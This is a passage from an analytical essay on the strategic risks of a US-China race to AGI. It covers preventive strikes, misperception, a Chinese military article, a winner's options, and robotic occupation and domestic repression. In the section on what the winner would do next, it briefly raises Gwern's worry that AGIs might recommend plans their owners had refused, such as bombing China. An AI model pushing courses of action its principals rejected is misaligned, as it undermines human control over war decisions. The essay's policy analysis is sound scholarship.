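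This result holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If both sides might wait, waiting could avoid the disaster. Tan acknowledges a RAND model in which restraint is stable when the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first, and says the model describes the choice governments face before a race begins. Together, the models suggest that preventing a race would be much easier than stopping one.

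Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. If the winner had to give the loser half of the prize, both sides would get the same amount no matter who deployed first, and neither would have a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits of superintelligence might reduce the pressure to hurry if the United States made it early and China believed it.

### When a preventive strike would make sense

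Horowitz starts at the other end and asks what Chinese leaders would have to believe before they attacked the United States to stop it from reaching AGI. He told ChinaTalk that the idea presumes three things:

- AGI is a finish line, and crossing it brings a sudden jump in capability.
- Second place is worthless, because the jump would immediately cancel out everything other countries have.
- Progress is visible enough for the attacker to know what to hit and when.

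He doubts all three. Because the definition of AGI keeps changing, people could still be arguing about it 15 years from now. A country that came second might catch up quickly, and intelligence agencies might not learn about a breakthrough in time. To attack, leaders would need to be almost certain that losing the race meant losing everything, including their nuclear deterrent. He thinks that if they had even a little doubt, they would prefer to wait and try to catch up, because attacking a nuclear-armed country is so dangerous. He adds that an attack in peacetime, with no crisis under way, would be close to unprecedented.

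History partly supports his view. No country has started a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from developing a new weapon. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it.

Horowitz disagrees with *The Manhattan Trap* less than he seems to. The paper, by Katzke and Futerman, argues that war would be likely if superintelligence were decisive and rivals knew it, but it does not claim that superintelligence would be decisive. If Horowitz is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has less reason to race. The case for racing depends on both an advantage large enough to justify the race and a rival that doesn't recognize it in time.

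Rendall and colleagues share several of Horowitz's doubts. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a strike would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. That would make AGI look like a finish line and make progress visible, so two of Horowitz's conditions would both seem to hold.

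Hostile acts short of war are more likely. Schneider accepted much of Horowitz's argument but suggested that relations could come to resemble those of Israel and Iran in the 2000s and 2010s, with assassinations and attacks like Stuxnet. Horowitz agreed that China could become "a lot more unpleasant", but thought the risk of getting caught would hold it back, because physically harming American researchers could start the war that Beijing wanted to avoid.

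The leading side could also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves, as well as to deny them to others. A government that expected to lose its lead within a year might see that year as its only chance to secure those advantages by force.

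### Acting on a belief

A mistaken belief that a rival has an advantage could be enough to cause a war. Rendall and colleagues write that fear of a disarming first strike could make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis" even if no such strike were possible. If China wrongly believed that American AI had found its missile submarines, it might fire early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

AI makes this kind of mistake easier to make. Nobody can count an AI system's abilities the way inspectors count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments as imprecise and often wrong. Two countries could each conclude that they would win. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its networks.

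Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. In one chapter, Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations more stable by bringing clarity. This would work only if the result was clear to both sides and neither attacked before AGI arrived.

Chinese officers have considered some of the same dangers. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, by Rong and Hu (2025). Both work at China's National Defense University, which trains the country's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and designed the Chinese military's first large-scale computer war game.

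Like Aschenbrenner, they think the most important effect of AGI would be to speed up science and technology. By contrast, they say the importance of cyberweapons now looks somewhat exaggerated. They expect fast swarms of autonomous weapons to favor the attacker, so that "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". They suggest that a much weaker side might have no chance to act.

Rong and Hu also see limits. They write that AGI could reduce miscalculation but make commanders overconfident, and that lack of experience with AGI makes it easy to overestimate an enemy's strength. They doubt that humans could safely let AGI decide when to fire, and they think it would deter much less without that authority. In their view, war would still be a way to make an enemy submit even if machines did the fighting. They end by urging readers to prepare for a surprise attack by an adversary using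 AGI.

One article can't show what China's leaders believe. The newspaper's editors check that its contents agree with official positions, so they at least considered these ideas acceptable to print. But the article appeared on page 7, in a regular column about future warfare, and much of it is questions. The person who translated it for LessWrong found no follow-up. Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models.

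The Chinese term for AGI can also mean simply "general-purpose AI". Rong and Hu avoid this confusion by using the English abbreviation and defining it as human-level intelligence. Many other Chinese documents are less clear, and analysts who read every use of the term as meaning AGI will overstate China's interest in it. Rong and Hu's article still shows that some influential military teachers took the idea seriously, which makes it riskier for the United States to assume that China would not notice what was at stake.

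### What the winner would do next

Even if its rivals failed to respond, the winner would need a plan, and Gwern complains that people who want to race don't offer one. Gwern calls it unserious to hope that the AGIs would think of something, because they might recommend a plan that their owners had already refused to carry out, such as bombing China.

Gwern also asks who would be in charge by then. Most people who argue for a race don't run governments, and the officials who inherit the lead may have other aims. This question is more pressing given Katzke and Futerman's fear about concentrated power, because whoever controlled the AI might be hard to remove.

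Gwern uses the Manhattan Project as an example of a race without a plan for afterward. The project was originally meant to get the bomb before Hitler. Gwern argues that once its leaders knew Germany and Japan had no serious projects, they should have asked what would come next. Instead they built the bomb, and the Soviet Union was then certain to want one. Gwern thinks the United States would have been much better off if it had not put itself in that position. This is hard to judge, because Soviet physicists already knew a bomb might be possible and could have built one later anyway.

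A state that won could try to threaten, disarm, occupy or govern its rival. AI would help more with some of these than with others.

Threats take fewer resources than other uses of force, and AI could make them more frightening and more precise. But the target has to believe both that the weapon works and that giving in will make it safer. Demonstrating a cyberweapon can reveal the flaw it exploits, which the target can then fix. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. A government that surrendered its AI projects would be even less able to resist the next demand. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that AGI could help states make binding promises, which might make threats more effective than better weapons would.

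Disarming a nuclear power by force would require destroying its hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and the disarmament might not last. The defeated side would still have its engineers and could rebuild in secret unless the winner attacked again or kept watch, which AI would help it do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States could frighten China into accepting its terms, or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

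### Could robots police a population?

Robots might make the most difference in occupation. American forces in Iraq never had enough people to keep order, and the US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gives 20 security personnel for every 1,000 residents as a common minimum. For China's 1.4 billion people, that would be 28 million. The world installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. At that rate, factories would need more than 45 years to make enough police robots, assuming each replaced one officer. If output doubled every year, they would finish in the sixth year. Occupying Taiwan, which has about 23 million people, would take fewer than 500,000 robots.

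The robots would also have to be good at policing. Horowitz shares Joshi's doubts about autonomous weapons in cities, and told ChinaTalk that cities are the last place he would expect to see them. Police have to tell dangerous people from bystanders every day. Better AI might learn to do this, and an occupier willing to kill bystanders could use the robots before then. But killing bystanders can give others a reason to resist.

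Robot police would probably help a government most against its own people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and roughly twice as many informants in a country of 16 million. AI could read every message and watch every camera with a fraction of that staff. Surveillance did not save the East German government in October 1989, when security forces let some 70,000 protesters march through Leipzig. Robots that always obeyed would have fired if ordered to. This potential for domestic repression is the most convincing part of Aschenbrenner's case for fearing permanent dictatorship.

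A foreign occupier would have to capture the country's cameras and records intact, or build its own, while the inhabitants tried to destroy them.

Conquerors have usually needed local people to do most of the work of governing. If AI and robots could collect taxes, run hospitals and keep the power on, an occupier might need nothing from the population, and refusing to cooperate would lose much of its force. That would make conquest more rewarding than it has been for a long time. It would not make the inhabitants loyal, which would matter to a conqueror that wanted a friendly democracy but not to one that wanted land, minerals or a halt to AI research.
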